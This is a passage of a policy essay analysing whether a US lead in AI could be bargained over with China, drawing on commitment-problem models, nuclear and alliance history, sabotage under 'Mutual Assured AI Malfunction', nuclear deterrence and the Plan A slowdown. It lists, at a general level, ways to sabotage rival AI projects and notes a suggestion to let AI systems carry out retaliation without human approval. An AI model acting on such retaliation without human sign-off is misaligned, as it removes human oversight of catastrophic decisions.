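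A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. Both sides promised not to attack each other, Iran repeated that it would never build nuclear weapons, and they gave themselves 60 days to settle the rest. Davenport (2026) reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Washington quickly licensed Iranian oil sales, but that the ceasefire broke down within two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships and retaliated. The 60 days ended on August 17 without a deal.

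In early December 2026, Iran and the United States are again arguing about who goes first. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before they meet, while American officials say they won't make concessions just to get a meeting. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says talks can resume once Iran is confident that Washington is serious, according to the People's Daily's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). He also wants terms that would prevent further attacks.

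Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed enrichment sites since June 2025, and nobody outside the country can account for its highly enriched uranium. In a statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Iran says there is no solid guarantee that what inspectors learn "would not be used for further attacks". This may be an excuse, since secrecy would also help Iran if it wants to keep the option of building a nuclear weapon. But the fear is reasonable after two bombing campaigns, and admitting inspectors would be riskier for Iran now than it was in 2016.

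James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explains the latest failure differently. In his article in the endowment's *Lessons from Iran's Nuclear Program and Recent Regional Conflict* (2026), he argues that almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran show that vague agreements fail and precise ones are more likely to succeed, even if they allow Iran more than would be ideal. He thinks the June memorandum ignored this. His point explains why the memorandum collapsed faster than the 2015 deal, but it does less to explain why the United States abandoned that deal in 2018, since it was one of the most detailed arms agreements ever written.

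### The American alliances after 1945

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry makes the best-known argument that a dominant state can make its restraint believable. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that wins a great war can dominate the others, go home, or join institutions that limit how it uses its power. If it joins such institutions, weaker states agree to cooperate because they have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The winner gets an order that is easier to maintain and may last after its own advantage fades.

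After 1945, the United States offered Western Europe money, access to its market, military protection and a voice in joint institutions. It paid early, giving about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952. In return, its allies accepted American leadership, and West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil.

No court enforced any of this. Even the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The American commitment became believable when the United States put an American general in charge of a joint command and stationed more than 300,000 troops in Europe, where a Soviet attack would have killed Americans from the first day. Ikenberry also stresses that the United States was an open democracy, so allied governments could follow its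 debates, lobby its officials and see a change of policy coming.

The Soviet threat gave both sides strong reasons to keep the bargain even without institutions, because the allies feared Moscow far more than Washington, and Washington needed them against Moscow. If that were the only reason the bargain held, the alliance should have weakened after 1991, when the threat disappeared and American superiority grew. Instead, NATO gained members, and the United States did not use its new position to rewrite the terms with its allies. This is the strongest evidence among these cases that a leader can become more powerful without exploiting those who trusted it.

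That evidence has limits. The United States produced nearly half of the world's manufactures in 1945, but that share was expected to fall as Europe and Japan recovered, so the allies who accepted the bargain were not facing a growing lead. American restraint was also incomplete. In 1956 Washington used financial pressure to force Britain out of its war over the Suez Canal, and in 1971 President Nixon ended the promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, without consulting those governments. In January 2025 President-elect Trump would not rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a founding member of NATO. Some allies never fully relied on the promise. Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, and France left NATO's joint command in 1966 and did not return until 2009.

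### Why some promises lasted

Five cases cannot show what makes a promise last, particularly since people remember betrayals better than kept promises, such as those made to Kazakhstan. But the differences between the cases are relevant to the theory.

| Bargain | How the stronger side's advantage changed | What the weaker side could do if the promise failed | How long the promise held |
|---|---|---|---|
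| Baruch Plan | shrank as the Soviets built a bomb | keep building its own bomb | no agreement |
| Libya | grew when Libya disarmed | very little | 7 years |
| Budapest Memorandum | grew as Ukraine disarmed and Russia recovered | fight with conventional weapons and ask for help | 19 years |
| Iran deal | changed little before 2018, then grew in 2024 | enrich uranium again | less than 3 years |
| American alliances | shrank as Europe recovered, then grew after 1991 | build its own weapons or leave | more than 75 years |

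Stronger states mostly kept promises to hand something over soon. Russia sent the reactor fuel, Libya and Iran got sanctions relief, and Europe got Marshall Plan aid. The promises that failed were about how a stronger state would behave years later. We would expect this pattern from Powell's model, in which only early transfers are secure.

Trump left the Iran deal despite its precise terms, close inspections and years of compliance. Iran could retaliate by resuming enrichment, and later did, but that prospect did not deter him.

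The alliances probably lasted because the United States gained bases, markets and political support from them every year. It would have lost these if it had started to coerce its allies seriously. Few people in Washington gained anything from Gaddafi's survival, or thought they gained much from Iran's recovery. If this is right, it helps Amodei's argument, since shared medicine, trade and technology could give a leader in AI a continuing interest in its partners' goodwill. But his coalition of democracies resembles the postwar alliance much more closely than a deal between Washington and Beijing would. China would join as a rival from outside the coalition, and Ikenberry thinks binding works best among democracies.

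China would also start from a far stronger position than Libya, Ukraine or Iran. It has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and an AI agreement would not require it to hand them over. If the United States later broke its word, China could still threaten terrible damage. How much that would reassure China depends on whether advanced AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, which Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree about. Other governments have seen an early military use of AI in the war in Iran. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on an AI program to identify its top-priority targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

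The AI case is harder because power could shift faster. The Budapest promise held for 19 years partly because Russia took a long time to recover. If an AI leader gained as much relative power in two years, the weaker state would have much less time to benefit from a deal or to notice that the leader's intentions were changing.

Refusing a deal also had different consequences in the nuclear cases. Stalin could refuse and still close the nuclear gap himself, and North Korea could refuse and keep its bombs. Libya and Ukraine accepted deals and became more vulnerable, largely because of what they gave up. In AI, the leader's advantage may grow whether or not the trailing state signs anything, so refusing would not preserve the present balance. The trailing state therefore has less to lose by signing, which is a good reason to think China might accept terms that Stalin would have rejected.

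## What can the trailing state do if it refuses, and when does refusing stop paying?

A state signs a bad deal only if its alternatives are worse. A state trailing in AI can keep racing, copy the leader's work, sabotage it, attack, rely on nuclear weapons for protection, or wait, and it can combine these options. Some would stop the shift in power, while others would only delay it. Powell's model does not capture this difference because it treats a single conflict as settling everything for good.

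### Racing on and copying

The trailing state's simplest option is to keep building. Aschenbrenner thought in *Situational Awareness* that China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He expected the largest data centers to be limited more by power than by chips, and China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. He also thought Chinese factories could make adequate AI chips, though at two to three times Nvidia's cost for the same performance.

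The chip forecast now looks much less accurate than when it was made. If Huawei falls as far behind Nvidia as the analysis that Anthropic cites suggests, China cannot close the gap with its own chips.

A trailing state that refuses a deal can steal the leader's technology, which is cheaper than developing its own. Aschenbrenner estimated that the American lead in algorithms could soon be worth as much as a data center 10 or even 100 times bigger, yet he thought a spy could pass on the essentials in a one-hour call. A thief could also take a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and skip the training. Aschenbrenner considered security at American labs in 2024 so poor that this would be trivial for China. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on. If AI systems do most of the research, a country with a small fraction of the leader's computing power can run far fewer of them,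 so theft narrows the gap but doesn't stop it from growing.

Even a partial catch-up could make a deal acceptable to the trailing state. In the worked example, the trailing state refuses because acting now is worth 0.32 per period and the best credible deal only 0.316. If racing and copying held the leader's later chance of winning to 0.8 instead of 0.9, that deal would be worth 0.392 and the trailing state could accept it. If the leader also set all the later terms, however, the deal would be worth only 0.202, and the trailing state would still refuse. A treaty that made the trailing state stop racing and spying would prevent this catch-up. The trailing state would therefore want to stay free to compete, while the leader would be offering it concessions to stop.

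Racing puts everyone at risk. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that governments that fear a dominant America might develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models why fear of an accident might not slow them down. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back is safe as long as its own weapons could survive an attack. In the model's race to AGI, a state that holds back loses everything to the winner without making a global catastrophe any less likely, because its rival carries on. The model assumes that the winner dominates completely. A government that expects second place to be tolerable has much less reason to race recklessly.

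China may have such a government. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Sabotage buys time

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets for an attacker: labs, chip factories, data centers, power plants, the models, and the researchers and investors behind them. The methods include missile strikes, hacking, assassination and interference that the victim may never notice. Some would cost very little, and Mueller notes that a cheap attack can be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

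The attacker also has a fair chance of avoiding serious punishment. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces would do much to discourage a strike large enough to cripple the American AI industry, which would take more than a few small attacks. But below some level of damage, an attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, and neither side knows in advance where that level is. If the victim can't tell who was responsible, it can't retaliate with confidence.

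A trailing state that expects decent treatment after the shift will accept much less risk to delay it by a year. Suppose that in the worked example the state gets 0.40 each year until the shift and 0.08 each year afterward, because the leader then dictates terms. An operation that postponed the shift by a year would gain the state 0.32 of one year's benefits, or about 1.5 percent of the value of the whole future. If the state expected 0.28 after the shift, the same delay would be worth about 0.6 percent. These calculations, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

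This test is harder to meet than the one in the threshold table, where a shift of 6 points was enough to justify an action that destroyed 5 percent of the benefits, but only if the action ended the contest. Sabotage rarely ends the contest. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret weapons program.

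AI projects would be hard to stop for similar reasons. Blowing up a data center does not destroy a model if the developer keeps a copy elsewhere. Damage to chip factories or power supplies would last longer, but the attack would be harder to hide. The leader would learn from each attempt what to protect, so the next would probably be harder. A delay helps the trailing state most if it can use the time to catch up. If it is falling behind because it lacks chips, it will face the same problem a year later.

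### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could prevent a bid for dominance altogether. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. Since every state can foresee this, none should try.

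A rival would begin with spying and covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and then to missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider sabotage easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, whether or not their governments have adopted it as policy.

MAIM relies on common knowledge. Each state must know that its rivals can detect and disable a dangerous project, and that its rivals know it can do the same to them. If American officials thought China could not get through their defenses, the threat of sabotage would not deter them, and China might then have to carry it out. Two governments might agree about who is ahead and still disagree about whether the one behind could disable the leader's project.

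Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to keep the threat working. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes their plan, in which the United States and China would communicate with and verify each other, develop effective ways to sabotage each other's projects, and watch each other closely. They would also build data centers in rural areas, where a rival could attack them without killing civilians.

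MAIM avoids part of the commitment problem because the trailing state keeps the means to punish the leader and so does not have to trust a promise. This is much like Debs and Monteiro's theory, where the prospect of attack stops a state from arming. But it works only while the trailing state can still disable the leader's AI projects. A leader could use better AI to find its own security flaws and spread its projects over more sites. Once the trailing state can no longer disable them, it has to rely on the leader's promises again. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the stalemate to postpone superintelligence, not to rule it out.

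Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. AI Frontiers sets out four problems of observation. The first is that computing power, chips and data centers, the milestones outsiders can most easily follow, are an imperfect guide to what a project can do, since a better algorithm may achieve with a modest data center what used to take a huge one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that nobody can count AI the way governments count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often very inaccurate. A state that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but acting on suspicion risks attacking a project that posed no threat.

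The other main doubt is whether sabotage would work. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that such schemes assume AI progress must pass through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The comparison is weak in at least one respect, because a nuclear aggressor faces the destruction of its cities, while a state that fails in a bid for superintelligence may lose some buildings and a year's work. If that state thinks success would make it dominant, it may accept the risk and try again.

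Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into separate claims, which helps show where people disagree. Great powers might well fear for their survival if one rival alone built superintelligence, but they might not respond by launching cyberattacks or bombing power plants, and such attacks might not stop the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI.

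In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If the urge to sabotage will exist anyway, they would rather channel it into a system of known threats than leave each government to improvise.

They have a point about the impulse, but the critics seem right about how well the system would work. A threat of sabotage could make the leader more cautious and give the trailing state something to bargain with, but it probably could not preserve the balance of power for long.

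### Would a trailing state go to war?

Researchers disagree sharply about the risk of preventive war over AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of views, and Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the low end.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly expect sabotage, which states could carry out without declaring war, while Burdette and his colleagues estimate the chance of war. A world with frequent hacking of AI labs and no war between great powers would fit both accounts fairly well. They do disagree about what a government would do if sabotage failed, which under MAIM would lead it to escalate.

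Rendall and colleagues take a position between these two. They see several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI program. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not eliminate the program, and an attack on its data centers would mean bombing a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think a government might run that risk again, especially if it could see that a rival's best AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

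Taiwan makes this more likely because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A conflict over Taiwan might also be one of the few ways China could slow the entire American AI industry at once, though it would cut off much of the world's chip supply, including China's own.

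Patell and Guest model when an attack would make sense to a government that cannot be sure of its rival's intentions. The leading state may mean well today but turn aggressive by the time it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The trailing state attacks if it thinks the chance of this is greater than the harm from a preventive conflict divided by the harm from being exploited. If the conflict would be a tenth as bad as exploitation, any chance above 10 percent is enough. If the conflict would be at least as bad as exploitation, the trailing state never attacks.

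Exploitation also depends on several uncertain events. Suppose Chinese leaders thought it 60 percent likely that a decisive advantage was possible, 50 percent likely that the United States would get one in that case, and 50 percent likely that it would then abuse it. The chance of exploitation would be 15 percent, above the 10 percent threshold. But in the model, a preventive conflict always removes the danger. If an attack had only a one-in-five chance of stopping the American program, the threshold would rise fivefold to 50 percent, and attacking would be a mistake.

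Nuclear war fails this test even more clearly. Powell's condition rules it out once a conflict would destroy half of what is at stake. A trailing state that expected the leader to set all the later terms might still see a reason to fight at that level, but not at higher levels of destruction. In the worked example, if a nuclear exchange destroyed 95 percent of the benefits, fighting at once would be worth 0.02 per period to the trailing state, while a deal in which the leader dictated everything after the first period would be worth 0.055.

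So a large attack looks like a poor choice for China, and Chinese leaders probably see it that way too. The danger comes from a smaller attack that Chinese planners expect to stay small.

### Sheltering behind nuclear weapons

A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can refuse a deal, fall behind and still be very hard to conquer. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet North Korea's weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. In his view, a country that used AI to grow immensely rich still could not seize a nuclear rival's territory.

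He compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the one with the better army. On this view, an AI lead would give Washington little power to impose its will on issues Beijing considers vital.

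The trailing state's nuclear weapons do not stop the shift in AI capability, but they limit what the leader can do with it. They also make a deal more credible, because the trailing state would not have to rely on the leader's goodwill for its survival. It could enforce a guarantee of noninterference itself, at least against invasion. Nuclear weapons would help much less against hacking, propaganda or economic pressure, because nuclear retaliation would be far out of proportion to the harm.

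The outcome then depends on whether the deterrent would survive the leader's progress in AI. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let a state find and destroy a rival's weapons before the rival could use them. Fearon replies that the rival would adapt, even without advanced AI. It could keep missile submarines in a large lake, such as China's Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. It could also hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defense.

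The debate is also about how certain of success an attacker would have to be. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the two researchers argue that even a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to do enormous damage to the United States. They think AI cannot provide the complete certainty most leaders would need to take that risk. They also point out that the United States did not use its temporary nuclear monopoly to conquer the world.

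The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a less comforting answer. Suppose π is the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. The strike pays if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If retaliation would cause a loss of 100 and mounting the strike would cause none, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than about 11. At 99 percent, the prize only has to be worth more than about 1. A leader who made decisions this way would not need to be certain of success. Fearon's point that nobody could test such a plan matters most here, because it means nobody could know π, the chance of success.

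The trailing state's main problem is adapting quickly enough. Even modest changes to American warheads usually take about a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate because protecting existing systems may take too long. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, submarine-detection technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life. These examples are American, but a trailing state would face the same problem with weaker AI to help it adapt.

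AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, makes the most direct case against Fearon. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A leader could then quickly build the sensors, interceptors and weapons for a disarming strike. A state with weaker AI would struggle to produce countermeasures in time, including Fearon's lakes and decoys, which may work in principle.

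Coates's view is closer to Fearon's. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. In a forthcoming manuscript that Patell and Guest cite, Coates concludes that the technical conditions make sole possession of powerful AI unlikely to bring such an advantage.

The evidence favors Fearon and Coates for the next several years, because detecting submarines and intercepting missiles takes physical equipment that nobody has built. After that, the answer depends on whether AI speeds up manufacturing as much as it speeds up research. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledged that a very fast takeoff could open windows of vulnerability before other states adapt.

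Protecting a deterrent can also make it more dangerous. A government that fears a disarming strike may spread out its weapons, loosen control over them or let computers make launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called the "dead hand", and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Relying on nuclear weapons would protect China's territory but increase the risk of accidental war.

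### Waiting

The trailing state can also refuse to sign and do little else. This has almost no immediate downside, and it is the best choice if the forecasts of American dominance turn out to be wrong.

Mueller thinks China might deliberately let the United States reach AGI first. It could then copy the technology and try to use it more effectively across its own economy and army. Sabotage would be counterproductive under that plan because it would damage the research China hoped to copy. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

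Patell and Guest suggest another reason for patience. A government might expect American dominance to be temporary because it believes it will eventually catch up or gain an advantage in another field. It would then need the United States to behave well only for a limited period. A state that expects the gap to be permanent does not have this reason to be patient.

A waiting state can make itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. China could do much the same. This would reduce what the leader could take by force, and unlike sabotage, it would give the leader no reason to retaliate.

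Declining powers sometimes accept their decline. Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then broke up without a major war, although it still had a vast nuclear arsenal. But Soviet leaders faced economic failure and revolt at home, and many had stopped believing in what they were defending. Xi Jinping's government treats the Soviet collapse as a warning, so "eternal 1991", Amodei's phrase for what he hopes to achieve, describes an outcome it wants to avoid.

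Waiting is dangerous because some of the other options disappear. If the leader gets better at protecting its data centers and stopping spies, a government that waited to see whether the lead was real may find out only after it can no longer respond.

### Early refusal and late surrender

Aschenbrenner says that once American victory is clear, the losing side's only option will be to negotiate, but the last footnote of the same essay describes another. He predicts a limited window before one state pulls away irreversibly, with "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before they produce a physical advantage such as impenetrable missile defense.

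Both statements can be true, but they apply at different times. A government could learn that it was going to lose well before the leader could disarm it. Fearon stresses that even brilliant designs need factories, trained people and thousands of decisions before they give an army new abilities, and Mueller assumes that countries will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. During that period, the trailing state could still act on what it knew. A longer delay would help in one way, by giving the leader more time to make payments it cannot take back.

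The worked example assumes that the leader's chance of winning a conflict will reach 0.9 in the next period, that δ is 0.95, that the leader hands over everything in the first period, and that acting settles the contest. The table shows how high the leader's current chance must be for the trailing state to do better by signing than by acting.

| Share of benefits that acting destroys | Acting pays until the leader's chance reaches, if the trailing state keeps the later surplus | Acting pays until the leader's chance reaches, if the leader sets the later terms |
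|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 20 percent | just over 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 50 percent | never pays | 0.80 |
| 95 percent | never pays | never pays |

If a conflict would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a trailing state that expects fair treatment stops gaining from refusal almost at once, while one that expects the leader to dictate terms gains from refusing until it has lost most of its power. A believable promise of fair terms later would therefore lead the trailing state to agree much earlier, perhaps before the most dangerous years.

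This effect is weaker when action would destroy little of the benefits. If the trailing state thinks it can settle the contest while destroying only 5 percent of them, even a believable promise of good terms will not satisfy it until the leader's chance reaches 0.80. Sabotage usually only delays the shift, so this row probably overstates the temptation to act, but planners who underestimate how quickly the leader would recover could still give in to it.

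Refusing without fighting can go on for longer. While racing, copying or a secure deterrent still works, the trailing state can decline every offer and lose only the benefits it would have received. It would willingly give these up if it thought signing would weaken it. Refusing stops being worthwhile once none of these options would improve its position, and Aschenbrenner is then right that the only option left is to negotiate.

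By then, though, the trailing state has little to bargain with. In the worked example, once the leader's chance settles at 0.9, fighting is worth 0.08 to the trailing state, and it would accept any terms that gave it more. It might sign a treaty promising noninterference and a share of new medicines, but it could not make the leader honor the promise. If the leader broke it a year later, the trailing state would still be better off complying than fighting.

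The leader would still need the trailing state's cooperation. Aschenbrenner wants the agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and that takes willing inspectors, border guards and police in every country that could build or hide it. A government that felt cheated could do this work badly. This gives the trailing state some leverage even after it has lost the contest, although AI that could monitor other countries without their help would reduce that leverage.

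Neither government will know exactly where it is in this sequence. China might think it still had time to stop the United States when it didn't, and launch an attack that only brought retaliation. It might also give up too early and accept harsh terms while its deterrent was still sound. If the United States makes its offer as soon as its own officials are sure of victory, Beijing may not be convinced yet, but if it waits until Beijing is convinced, the offer will come after the years when sabotage was most tempting.

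## Could the two sides limit or share the lead itself?

In Powell's model, the leader grows stronger whatever the two sides agree to, so they can only bargain over what it gives the other side beforehand. But governments also bargain over power itself when they limit their navies, scrap missiles or pull troops back from a border. If the trailing state fears a growing lead, the leader could agree to a smaller one.

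### A deal about power instead of payment

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that can divide both the benefits in dispute and a stock of capabilities, such as warships. A state's share of the capabilities determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. The rising state can therefore give up capabilities today so that it won't be strong enough to demand better terms tomorrow. When the states can bargain over capabilities, they never fight in the model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

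In the worked example, the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the trailing state refuses a deal because acting now is worth 0.32 per period to it. If the leader will set all the later terms, the trailing state can accept a deal in which the leader hands over everything in the first period and caps its later chance of winning at about 0.64. The leader gives up most of its rise but still averages 0.68 per period, compared with 0.48 from a conflict.

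The United States did something similar in 1922. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but America had the larger economy and had announced that it would build a navy "second to none". America then proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the growth of its own navy as well as the other signatories', and it scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The limits lasted until Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or America, withdrew at the end of 1936.

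Chadefaux's result depends on conditions that AI may not meet. One is that states can trade capabilities in small amounts. He gives the first nuclear weapon as an example of a capability that can't be divided, because a state either has a bomb or it doesn't. A rising state in that position may have to choose between giving up so much that it becomes the one in danger and giving up so little that its rival attacks anyway. AI that could take over AI research might be similarly hard to divide.

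Knowledge and skill are also hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because they produce little military power without material resources. That is a reason to limit chips, which governments can count, rather than ideas.

Power also has to be separable from the benefits. A battleship does little except fight, but a data center earns money and could also be used to design weapons, so a leader that limits its AI gives up income too. Chadefaux finds that when power and benefits can't be separated, war becomes possible again if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it won't make large sacrifices now to keep the peace later. He guesses that the most dangerous pair is a rising democracy and a declining autocracy, since elected leaders may be less patient. He warns that nobody can observe how patient a government is, but the AI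 rivalry closely matches this pair.

Concessions to one rival also weaken a state against others, and they can provoke a backlash at home. In 1930 a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after his government signed the naval agreement that followed the Washington treaty.

An AI leader may have a simpler reason to refuse a cap. The 0.68 in the example is better for it than fighting, but worse than growing to 0.9 undisturbed. If it expects its rival only to protest and refuse to sign, it has no reason to accept a cap unless it fears the technology itself.

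### Giving up power in steps

Limits on AI would probably bind the trailing state too. A state that gives up a source of strength bargains from a weaker position afterward and might face one demand after another. James Fearon studied this problem in a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, which Powell explains and extends.

In Fearon's model, two states divide a territory, and the more a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war. Fearon found that the weaker state never fights over the first small loss, even though it can see where the demands are leading, provided that a small loss of territory causes only a small loss of strength. The other side always demands the most that the weaker state would give up rather than fight.

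For example, suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, and both sides discount the future by 5 percent a year. A state that holds 40 percent would accept losing about 1.2 percent of its remaining share each year. After 56 years it would have lost half of its original share without ever having a good reason to fight.

Powell shows that this fails if a state's strength drops suddenly at some point, as it might when the state gives up a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, a drop of any size leads to war if the states are patient enough, because he treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which hardly matters over a long future. Powell finds it more natural to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of all the benefits. The drop then has to be much larger to cause war. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits,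 the drop must be at least 25 points, the same threshold as for a growing lead.

A treaty that required China to shut down its frontier AI projects immediately could cause such a drop, because China would lose its chance to catch up and much of its bargaining power. The table applies the worked example to this case. The trailing state starts with a 0.4 chance of winning, the leader sets the later terms, and a period is one year.

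| Fall in the trailing state's chance of winning over the year | Share of that year's benefits it needs in return |
|---|---|
| none | 32 percent |
| 1 point | 47 percent |
| 2 points | 62 percent |
| 4 points | 93 percent |
| 5 points | 108 percent |
| 30 points | 488 percent |

The leader can offer the other side enough to accept a gradual loss of power, but if that loss exceeds about 4.5 points a year, even conceding everything in dispute is not enough.

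Matched steps avoid most of this problem. If each side closes a data center, or both stop training larger models on the same day, the trailing state's chances may not fall at all, in which case it needs only the 32 percent in the top row. Each side can also stop after any step if the other doesn't follow. Baruch and Gromyko could not find such a sequence in 1946, when each wanted the other to take the risky step first.

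But matched steps work only if the agreement controls how fast power shifts. In Fearon's model, power shifts only as fast as the stronger side demands, so that side can slow the shift by asking for less. In Krainin's work on slow shifts, power keeps shifting whatever the two sides agree to, and small changes can add up to a reason for war. An AI treaty that limited Chinese projects step by step while American systems kept improving would have the same problem, so the steps have to slow the American side as well.

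### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for limiting or sharing the lead is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Plan A, whose six authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*. Its scenario is a recommendation to governments, not a forecast, and has superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030.

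*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which the two countries first declare their computing power, then pause new training runs and negotiate longer-term rules. They then prohibit an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve at a rapidly increasing speed. Companies publish how they train their models, which lets competitors in other countries catch up.

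The plan also has to work if one side cheats. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes how each country would hold kill switches for the other's new chips or be able to destroy the data centers that house them. The United States might build data centers in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's new computing power without killing anyone or attacking its homeland. If the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

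This goes further than a promise of restraint, because it would shrink the lead. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from an AI research group, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent. In Chadefaux's terms, the leader gives up much of its future strength, so its rival doesn't have to trust the leader's goodwill.

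Forethought's main objection is that computing power would keep growing during the pause on software, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that began in 2033 would therefore run 25 times faster than before the deal, and one that began in 2040 about 600 times faster, so that a year of progress might take a day. The deal would postpone the sudden shift in power but make it much larger if it came. A reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong thinks these speed estimates are too high, because research depends on more than computing power and some experiments take time however many chips a lab has.

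The threat of destruction may also be hard to believe. Suppose the United States broke the deal in 2040. China could destroy America's new data centers, but it would expect to lose its own. Each country would be left with the older chips it had kept in storage, and China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth. China would keep the chip designs and algorithms it had learned during the deal, but punishing the United States would still make its disadvantage in computing power much worse. Forethought adds that the punishing side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would wipe out most of both economies. It suggests letting AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, which would make the punishment more certain but would also make a false alarm disastrous.

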